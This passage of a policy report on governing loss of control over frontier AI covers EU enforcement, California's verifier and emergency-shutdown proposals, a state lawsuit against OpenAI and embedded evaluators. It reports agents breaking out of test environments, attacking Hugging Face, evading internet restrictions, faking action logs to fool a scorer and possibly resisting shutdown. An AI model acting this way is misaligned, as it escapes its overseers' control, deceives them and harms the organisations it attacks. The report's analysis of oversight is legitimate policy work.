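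Signatories also have a continuing role through a taskforce they have set up, chaired by the AI Office, to make sure that companies apply the code consistently. In its description of the taskforce, the Commission mentions no place for the academics and campaigners who commented on the drafts. Much of the chapter depends on words such as "appropriate" and "adequate", so applying the code consistently will involve settling much of what it means in practice.

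### Objections from both sides

The provider workshops are the clearest evidence that large developers had privileged access to the drafting. A campaign group could answer the survey and speak in its working group, but it could not hear what companies told the chairs in the workshops or reply to it there. In the chairs' defence, they had to find out what developers could test and how, and few other people knew. The workshops also don't prove that the companies got the text they wanted, and the final version contains duties a developer would have reason to resist, such as giving outsiders a version of its model with few safeguards.

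Companies probably had more influence simply because a voluntary code fails if nobody signs it. The chairs needed a text that OpenAI and Google would accept, regardless of who attended the workshops. This is a general weakness of writing rules together with the companies that must follow them. It was less serious here than with a pure pledge, because a company that refused to sign would still be subject to Article 55.

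In their statement, the chairs acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", but still considered the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. They also had a legal reason for restraint, since a code that explains a law cannot add whatever requirements its drafters want. That is a fair answer on whistleblowing, which other EU legislation covers. It is less convincing on the missing performance indicators, because measuring whether a developer has met an existing duty would not have created a new duty.

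Gardhouse and colleagues warn that wide discretion for developers, combined with industry's part in setting standards, could dilute the limits on AI agents. The best example is that developers choose their own tiers. Defenders of this approach usually argue that developers understand their models better than anyone else and that thresholds fixed in 2025 would soon have been out of date. This is a good reason to let companies propose the tiers, but not to let them make the final decision. The AI Office can question their choices, because every signatory must give it an unredacted copy of its framework. It could ask the company that chose 50% in the example above why its competitor chose 10%.

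Meta made the opposite complaint, that the code went well beyond the Act. The complaint has some merit. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models but does not mention outside evaluators, who appear only as one option in the Act's explanatory recitals, while the code generally requires them. However, signing the code is voluntary, and Meta can show in another way that it complies with the Act.

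Meta's freedom in practice depends on what the AI Office accepts from companies that have not signed the code. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the office expects developers either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in some other way. Mätzler is a lawyer who represents developers, so he has seen the office's approach from their side. If he is right, the code is becoming the standard for all developers and something close to binding law, even though companies could decline to sign it. People who want strict rules on loss of control may welcome that, but it would matter more who influenced the drafting.

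### Enforcement since August 2026

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Since then, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion, and a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to 30% of it.

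The Commission sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mätzler dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because Mätzler's firm works with the recipients and 29 August was a Saturday.

Accounts also differ on what the Commission asked and which companies it asked. According to Mondaq, the Commission sent requests about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release to companies it has not named. It sent separate requests about copyright and training data to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about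 their safety and security measures. Mondaq's version is more specific and probably right. If so, far fewer than 30 developers have had to answer questions relevant to loss of control.

The companies may not have had to answer. Mondaq describes the requests as legally binding, but Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that, for some AI systems the office supervises, a company may ignore a simple request but risks a fine if it replies with false or misleading information. It is unclear whether the same distinction applies to requests about models. In practice, few large developers would want to start their relationship with a new regulator by refusing to reply, and the office can evaluate a model itself if the answer is unsatisfactory.

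The Commission has linked its new powers to the summer's incidents. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the requests followed cases in which models had broken out of their test environments, and that the Commission is building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that, in extreme cases, the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) calls this the Act's strongest measure and says Brussels had not previously raised it in public over specific incidents.

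By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no fine, recall or other penalty against any developer of a general-purpose model. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and a request for information is not a finding that anyone broke the law. The Commission does fine large technology companies under its other digital laws. According to etailment, it ordered Google in July to pay a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act.

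The office may also lack the staff to handle a difficult case. In 2025 the chairs recommended 100 staff for its AI safety unit and 200 for enforcing the Act as a whole, and complained that nobody there was assigned to follow developments at the frontier. The office has since gained a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford. These advisers can help it interpret a developer's report, but it will need its own engineers to rerun the tests.

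A case about the Hugging Face attack would also raise the question of whether the Act covers unreleased models. The Act places its duties on companies that put a model on the EU market, but most of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, says that the rules cover a model's whole lifecycle, and the code also includes development before release. If a court read the Act more narrowly, the AI Office could question OpenAI about GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that powered a few of the agents, but perhaps not about the research model.

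## California's independent verifiers and proposed shutdown power

The EU relies on public officials to check what AI developers tell them, and it may have too few. California is trying to build up private organisations that can do much of the checking. The idea comes largely from *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), in which Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argued that governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI and cannot revise them fast enough.

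In a regulatory market, the government sets the outcome it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Every AI company must hire one of these regulators but can choose which. For robot taxis, the government might allow no more than one serious crash in ten million miles. One regulator might inspect its clients' software, while another might test their cars on a track. The two would compete on price and quality, and if cars from the second regulator's clients crashed too often, the government would take away that regulator's licence.

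Without that threat, companies would tend to pick the most lenient regulator. But the threat works best when the state can count failures, and severe loss of control is too rare for that. Suppose the chance of a disaster each year is 1% among one regulator's clients and 2% among a more lenient regulator's clients. Over five years, the stricter regulator has about a 95% chance of seeing no disasters and the lenient one about 90%, so the state would probably see no difference. It would have to judge the regulators by how many smaller incidents their clients had, or by their methods, which takes the expertise that governments supposedly lack.

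### How SB 813 lost its legal shield

California's version began in 2025 as SB 813, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney. It would have let the Attorney General designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", each with its own plan for keeping the risks of AI acceptably low. If one of them certified a model, the model's developer would have gained strong protection against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Certification was voluntary, so this protection was the main reason to seek it.

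The state's role grew as the bill changed. A California State Assembly analysis of a 2026 version describes a new state commission that would write two sets of standards, one for complying with California law and one for going well beyond it. The commission would also set criteria for designating qualified auditors as "independent verification organizations". Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. According to Mondaq, the signed law keeps that name for the verifiers but has an existing body, the Government Operations Agency, designate them.

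The signed law removed most of the legal protection that the early bill offered developers. If someone sues over harm that a model caused, the developer's audit is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. For example, if an agent deleted a clinic's patient records and the clinic sued, a certificate could have defeated the claim under the early bill. Under the signed law, the developer can tell the court about its audit, but the clinic can argue that the audit was superficial.

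This is better for people whom AI harms, but it gives developers less reason to pay for an audit. An audit also carries some legal risk, because the report must set out remedies for any deficiencies the auditor found. If the developer had left a deficiency unrepaired, the clinic's lawyers would want to use the report as evidence.

### What the law already requires

California's main law on frontier developers is SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025. A year earlier he had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Before training a covered model, developers would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown". Critics mainly objected to the bill's shutdown requirement, its new liability for harm and its identity checks on cloud computing customers, according to *California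 Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025).

After the veto, a group of experts advised the state to "trust but verify" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to satisfy the bill's opponents, according to another California State Assembly analysis. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law also bars retaliation against employees who report such dangers.

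*California SB 53* (2025) sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation, far below the EU's maximum fine. In the bill's findings, the Legislature also acknowledged that smaller companies' models might become dangerous later and require another law.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The relevant section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, shortens the deadline to 24 hours when the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. However, CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that few incidents are serious enough to count. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody.

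Another category that might have covered that attack applies when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Some of OpenAI's agents faked records of their actions, but they were trying to fool an automatic scorer, so OpenAI could argue that they had not deceived the company. A law about loss of control should not depend on whether a model was trying to fool the developer or the developer's software.

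SB 53 is clearer than the EU's AI Act about models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from such use. The office may share these summaries only with people who need to know, which protects trade secrets but prevents outside researchers from checking the summaries.

SB 813's companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to Mondaq, from 1 January 2029 anyone who sells or carries out a "covered AI audit" in California must be registered with the Government Operations Agency. A covered audit examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a study of whether a model can copy itself might not count unless some law required it. Auditors must keep their reports for ten years, and the agency can deregister those who break the rules and refer them to the Attorney General.

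Auditors may not have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and may not assess their own earlier work. They also may not assign anyone to audit a subject that person was responsible for at the client in the previous 12 months. For example, an engineer who left OpenAI's containment team in March 2029 could not audit OpenAI's containment work until March 2030, but she could audit Anthropic's immediately. The general rule on conflicts of interest would have to cover an auditor who hopes the client will hire him next year.

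Registered auditors may apply to become independent verification organizations if they can show expertise in assessing AI risks. Auditors the agency designates must report every year on their methods, governance and funding. The agency must publish the criteria by 1 May 2027. Mondaq gives both that date and 1 December 2027 for the opening of the register. California law still does not require any developer to hire an auditor.

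Illinois requires developers to undergo independent audits. New York's RAISE Act is more like California's SB 53, but it sets a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents. Large developers will have 72 hours to report one once the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 nine days after signing the auditing laws, in response to incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of their test environments. The order brought some of the laws' deadlines forward by about a year. It also asked for recommendations by 16 November on verifiers who would work inside AI companies, independent checks of safety frameworks, wider incident reporting and a "kill switch". The order does not itself require a shut-off, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

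### What the state proposes to add

Newsom released the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. Its proposals would change most of the existing arrangements, but none has become law. The legislature returns on 7 December, and Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

| Subject | Law in early December 2026 | Proposal |
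|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Large developers write and publish their own frameworks | The state sets baseline standards |
| Independent checks | Voluntary | Compulsory during training, development and deployment |
| Choice of verifier | The developer chooses | The state considers assigning verifiers |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 48 hours, or 24 hours if a catastrophe is imminent |
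| Whistleblower protection | Employees | Contractors and former employees too |
| AI that designs AI | No limit | Disclosure of the computing power used, and possible limits |
| Emergency shutdown | No specific state power | The state can order it |

Accounts differ on who wrote the report. CalMatters says a panel of four experts drew up the recommendations. The experts were three professors, including Hadfield, and the former technology executive Jason Goldman. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Government Operations Agency developed the report after consulting the experts and the Office of Emergency Services. The official account is probably more accurate about who had the final say.

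None of the four represented an AI developer, so the companies had no formal part in the group. This made it harder for them to weaken the text, but nobody else outside government and this small group had a recognised role in drafting it either. The experts had only 54 days between the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) and the deadline. The process was more like expert advice to a government than multistakeholder rule-making. Companies and campaigners will have a chance to influence the rules when the legislature considers a bill, as with any other law.

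Although Hadfield was one of the advisers, the report's proposal differs from Clark and Hadfield's regulatory market in two ways. The state would write baseline standards, whereas they wanted it to set outcomes and let private regulators choose the methods. The state might also assign verifiers to companies, which would end much of the competition for clients. Verifiers would still need a licence, which the state could revoke if they lost their independence or expertise. This is closer to ordinary regulation with private inspectors, and it suits a danger whose outcomes are too rare for competing regulators to learn from.

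The limits on AI that designs AI address recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they devoted to automating AI research, and the state could cap it. It would be hard to decide what counts as automated research. A company might report that 30% of its computing power went to automated research, while a competitor doing the same work reported 5% because an engineer approved each experiment with a click. A cap would then favor the competitor for adding a token human check.

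The report deals only with catastrophic risk, not job losses or automated discrimination, and none of its main proposals addresses passive loss of control.

### A shutdown order, step by step

Suppose agents running on a developer's new model break into the control systems of several California power companies in 2028. The developer says only a few customers are responsible and wants to keep the model running.

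The developer would have to act first. The Dubai newspaper Al Bayan reports that the state would step in only if a grave danger arose, such as a threat to life or a major cyberattack, and the company could not or would not contain it. The power companies' case could meet both conditions if officials thought the developer's response inadequate.

Officials would then need evidence. The Bureau of AI blog post *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that an "emergency" is a matter of judgement, and that the published summaries do not specify what would prove one. This gap is serious because if officials had to be nearly certain, the order would come too late, but if suspicion were enough, they could shut down a harmless system. One solution would be to require a licensed verifier to confirm from the developer's logs that the agents were attacking and that the developer had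 failed to stop them. A verifier already working inside the company could do this within hours, while an outsider might need days just to get access.

Newsom's announcement gives the power to order a shutdown to "the state" without naming an official. The Office of Emergency Services would be an obvious choice, since it already receives incident reports. A single official could act faster than a group but would be easier for a governor to pressure. Requiring a second signature from someone the governor cannot dismiss would reduce that risk, though it would delay the order by perhaps an hour.

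The order can be partial. According to Al Bayan, the report asks companies to work out containment procedures with their cloud providers, including ways to restrict access, disable agents and halt training, and treats a full shutdown as a last resort. In the example, the state could first order the company to disable the agents but leave the model available as a chatbot, so a hospital could keep using it to summarise patients' notes. If the attacks continued, the state could order a complete shutdown.

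The company could challenge the order in court, but would have to obey it in the meantime. Requiring immediate compliance is probably right for a fast-moving attack, because a week's delay for legal argument would defeat the purpose of an emergency power. But a mistaken order would be expensive. A company earning $50 million a day from the model would lose $500 million if a court took ten days to find that the order was wrong.

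A law would also need a rule for ending the shutdown order, which the governor's announcement does not provide. The temporary restraining order used in federal courts is a useful precedent. A judge can issue one without hearing the other side, but it normally expires after 14 days unless the court extends it. A shutdown order could likewise expire unless the state persuaded a judge to continue it. A verifier would have to check that the company had fixed the problem before the model went back into use.

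### Whether anyone could carry it out

A shutdown is much easier to order than to carry out. If the model runs only in the developer's own data centre, engineers can stop its processes and cancel its passwords. If other companies run it on their servers, each of them has to act as well. According to Al Bayan, the report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are difficult to disable. An order to the developer of an open-weight model would achieve almost nothing. To avoid requiring the impossible, SB 1047 defined a full shutdown to cover only the copies that the developer controlled.

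A shutdown can be slow even within one company. In July 2026, OpenAI needed ten days to find and stop the models involved in its incident. Under the report's proposal, developers of large AI systems would have to show that they can shut down their models, and independent experts would regularly test the procedure. The experts would also check whether models resist shutdown or copy themselves elsewhere. Regular testing may prove more useful than the state's power to order a shutdown, because practice helps whoever decides to stop the model, and in most emergencies that will be the developer.

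The shutdown power would not have stopped the break-in at Hugging Face, because nobody knew whose agents were responsible during the two and a half days it lasted, and officials would not have known whom to order to shut down. The 48-hour deadline would not have helped either if it ran from discovery, since OpenAI disclosed its role one day after learning of it. An embedded verifier could have helped earlier, in late May or June, if it had seen the agents' message board and understood what it meant. But OpenAI's own staff saw the board and the attack still happened, so the verifier would also have needed a duty to report what it saw, and someone would have needed the power to act on the report.

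### Who pays the verifier

Auditors who depend on AI companies for future contracts have a reason to be lenient. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, which can choose not to work with them again. Unpaid auditors can face this pressure too. OpenAI set the terms of METR's unpaid investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and a company might give less access next time to a verifier that annoyed it.

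The report's suggestion that state officials could assign verifiers addresses this directly. There is good evidence for a similar arrangement in pollution auditing. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. The experiment randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their plants reduced their pollution.

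The repeated measurements are harder to copy for AI, because two teams of evaluators may reasonably disagree about whether a model is likely to evade its monitors, while two inspectors can put the same probe in the same chimney. Assigning auditors at random would still remove their incentive to please the client. It would not show whether they were right, so the state would need some experts of its own to repeat a sample of the tests.

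People who can do this work are also scarce, and they often move between government, research and companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 group that recommended "trust but verify", is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer and in that role welcomed the new report's attention to independent evaluation. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would make verifiers more independent but leave fewer of them.

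The report's proposed surcharge on auditors' fees could make this worse. It would raise money for CalCompute, a planned public computing service. If a developer paid $10 million for an audit, a 10% surcharge would add $1 million to its bill and give it a reason to ask for a smaller audit. The state could avoid the problem by setting a minimum scope for each audit, or by basing the charge on developers' revenue instead.

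### The suit against OpenAI

California can already act against a developer without new laws. On 16 November, the day the report was due, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes this as the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks.

Bonta bases the case on consumer protection and public nuisance. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* does not list SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, among the statutes. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its experiments, and that it endangered people and disrupted organisations by testing dangerous models without proper safeguards. He wants the court to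 order safer testing and impose financial penalties.

The complaint dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and treats the incident as a security failure, calling the attack entirely foreseeable given what OpenAI knew about its models and its test environment. This approach makes sense for a prosecutor, because a court can hold a company responsible for a weak sandbox without deciding what an agent wanted. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but according to OpenAI's technical report, its own investigators found the first clue.

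According to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious each incident was. On Stix and colleagues' scale, all of them could be deviations. That would not excuse OpenAI, because dozens of small escapes would have given it good reason to expect a larger one.

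OpenAI has replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI also points to its published technical report, the outside investigation it commissioned and its improved safeguards. No court has yet tested the allegations. OpenAI's complaint that it has been unfairly singled out has some merit, but it does not answer the charge that the company promised closer oversight than it provided.

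The suit weakens the argument that California needs an entirely new regime, because older law already lets the state ask a court to change how a developer tests its models. But it also shows the limits of relying on older law, since Bonta filed it four months after the attack. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigations by answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A verifier with a legal right to the logs would not have needed a subpoena to see them.

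### Other states and Washington

Software companies reasonably fear that each state will write its own rules. A developer might have to report an incident within 48 hours in California and 72 hours in New York, using different forms and definitions of an incident, and hire a separate auditor for Illinois. States are more likely to conflict on these details than on the basic duties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares American state bills with foreign rules and finds the same measures recurring, such as writing safety frameworks, publishing them and assessing risks. SB 813 also directs the Government Operations Agency to avoid duplication by accepting audits done for similar requirements elsewhere, after a check for gaps.

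A single federal law could solve the problem by overriding, or "pre-empting", the states' laws. Congress has so far declined to pass one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's laws remain in force unless Congress or a judge intervenes. The White House accord that Trump and six companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary.

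How far California can go depends largely on whether a federal law sets a minimum or a maximum for state rules. On 19 November, the day after Newsom released his report, three members of the House of Representatives published an outline of a SAFE AI Act. According to the Bureau of AI, the act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and allow emergency orders to stop dangerous models. Sara Jacobs, one of its sponsors, says it would set a minimum and let states adopt stronger protections. An updated version of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would reportedly guarantee independent verification organizations access inside AI companies, a guarantee California has only discussed.

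California could keep its verifiers and add its own shutdown power if federal law set only minimum standards. If federal law also capped what states could require, companies that found California's rules too demanding could ask Congress to replace them with weaker ones for the whole country. The best argument for national rules is that a California shutdown order could affect people in other states, who hadn't voted for the officials who gave it. A model that runs in one data centre may serve customers in all 50 states, so a hospital in Ohio that used the model would lose the service too.

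## Company pledges and the White House accord

Congress has set no safety duties for frontier developers, so outside a few states the American public depends largely on what the companies promise. Some of these promises are in the developers' own safety policies, and others are in an accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. A company can act on a promise without waiting for a legislature, but it can also change or drop the promise.

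### How a company's safety framework works

A developer's safety framework, like the EU's code of practice, ties safeguards to thresholds for dangerous abilities, and the company tests each new model against those thresholds.

NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* describes two thresholds in Anthropic's March 2025 policy. A model that could help a "moderately-resourced state program" develop chemical and biological weapons would need new security protections before release. A model that could fully do the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher would trigger a similar response. The second threshold matters more for loss of control because a model that does AI research helps build successors that people may understand less well.

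Two months later, Anthropic applied the policy to Claude Opus 4. According to CNBC's *Anthropic adds Claude 4 security measures to limit risk*, the company had not determined whether the model had crossed the weapons threshold, but switched on the stricter safeguards as a precaution. It decided that Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, did not need them. Anthropic made both decisions itself, and nobody outside the company could have overruled it had it been less cautious.

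Anthropic used to promise to pause development if a model was dangerous and the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 of its safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that unconditional promise and relies more on published safety plans and risk reports. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

There is a reasonable argument for the change. If the leading developer is three months ahead of its closest rival and pauses for six months, the rival catches up after three. The dangerous kind of model then arrives only three months later than it would have, and from a different company. However long the leader pauses, the delay is never longer than its lead. But the condition releases Anthropic from its promise when the race is close, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

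### What the companies stopped in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in 2026, although no regulator had ordered them to. Posts by the companies and reports by Axios, Reuters and the Press Trust of India describe the main cases. Several involved reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour.

| Company | What it stopped | What prompted it | How long |
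|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | The Hugging Face attack | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | External cybersecurity evaluations and its riskier training environments | Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests | Several weeks for the training environments, according to its post of 31 August |
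| OpenAI | All other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models | An agent in training got round internet restrictions on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot | Until OpenAI is confident that it has additional safeguards |
| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | Shelved, according to reports of 28 September |

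The Associated Press instead linked OpenAI's September pause to the discovery that the company's agents had probed US government websites during the summer. Both events may have contributed.

The shelved release is the best evidence for self-restraint, because OpenAI gave up a product after its own tests and before the public version could do harm. The other stoppages followed incidents. The August pauses were also short. Two weeks is enough time to install better monitors but probably not to work out why training produces agents that break rules. An agent got past its internet restrictions again only 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run.

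It is hard to know how voluntary any of this was. The European Commission had gained the power to fine developers on 2 August, and several American authorities were interested. A company that expects an investigation has reasons to stop other than its safety policy. OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume, and its condition in September was its own confidence, which outsiders could not check.

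### Pacing the frontier

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI, which he says has made progress drastically faster since about the summer. Second, the Hugging Face attack convinced him that a more capable swarm with the same flaws could be catastrophic. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

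Pacing, as Amodei defines it, means that companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about deception from them. Researchers can learn much more from current models, so he believes an extra year or two of work could greatly reduce the risk. He links the phrase "pacing the frontier" to an open letter of that name by AI employees.

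Amodei proposes three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Then, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. A developer that slowed down alone would lose ground to its competitors, so Amodei wants a coordinated slowdown that gives companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Some kinds of coordination would need government support because of legal obstacles such as competition law, which generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, he calls regulation of all American frontier developers the most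 effective method because it would cover companies unwilling to cooperate.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace the frontier and promised evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk of xAI replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Trump, however, rejected a slowdown, and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

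Some critics object because the request comes from the AI industry itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but questions whether the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The American Conservative's article goes further and predicts a cartel, because new companies could not afford to follow rules that Anthropic can.

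The cartel charge is somewhat persuasive against a common speed limit, because if every developer slows down equally, the leader stays in front, whatever its motives. It is much less persuasive against embedded evaluators, who could burden only the companies that have to admit them. A law could also exempt small developers, as California's law exempts them from some of its duties.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

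Outside evaluators had tested models before, but usually under conditions the developer set. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, for example, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account.

Embedded evaluators have started work at Anthropic. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents or its practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

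These terms followed a dispute over what evaluators could publish. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over publication to protect their trade secrets. Most of Anthropic's other evaluators still have less freedom. The company is setting up three tiers of access, and only METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest and needs approval to publish.

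Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison works against the company. Large banks have teams of examiners with decades of experience, while six people at Anthropic must read an enormous volume of internal material and also design their own tests. Bank examiners also work for a public authority that can act on what they find, whereas METR can only publish its findings.

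Evaluators' financial ties to the companies they assess are another difficulty. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic wants evaluators with no shares in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. Yet it named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for that work and already runs a joint business group with the firm. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody who does other significant business with a laboratory should assess it.

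The American Conservative claims that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years. Tom's Guide instead reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over that time, so the fee may be much smaller. The magazine also objects to METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies. One of METR's funders is Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Amodei's sister. These ties are worth disclosing, but they give Anthropic less leverage over METR than a contract would.

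### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, two months after Altman's promise. The table draws on OpenAI's and the assessors' terms, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and on Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
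| Apollo Research | Over four months, whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff it may speak to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Over six weeks, the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
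| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

This work is useful, but the assessors don't have the same access as employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI responded that there are no standards yet for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Assessors can also ask to speak to other employees. When the agreements became public, OpenAI and Apollo had not given a start date for their four-month project.

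The missing access would have mattered in the Hugging Face case, where the most important unanswered question is why responders let a suspicious test continue in June. An assessor would want to read the responders' messages and interview them. Under its terms, Apollo could publish what they said only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it some other way. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal, which is better than silence but would leave the question open. The blogger thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, although this was central to Amodei's proposal.

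In October OpenAI fired three researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, employees who see an agent misbehave might also now hesitate to tell outside evaluators.

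### What six companies signed at the White House

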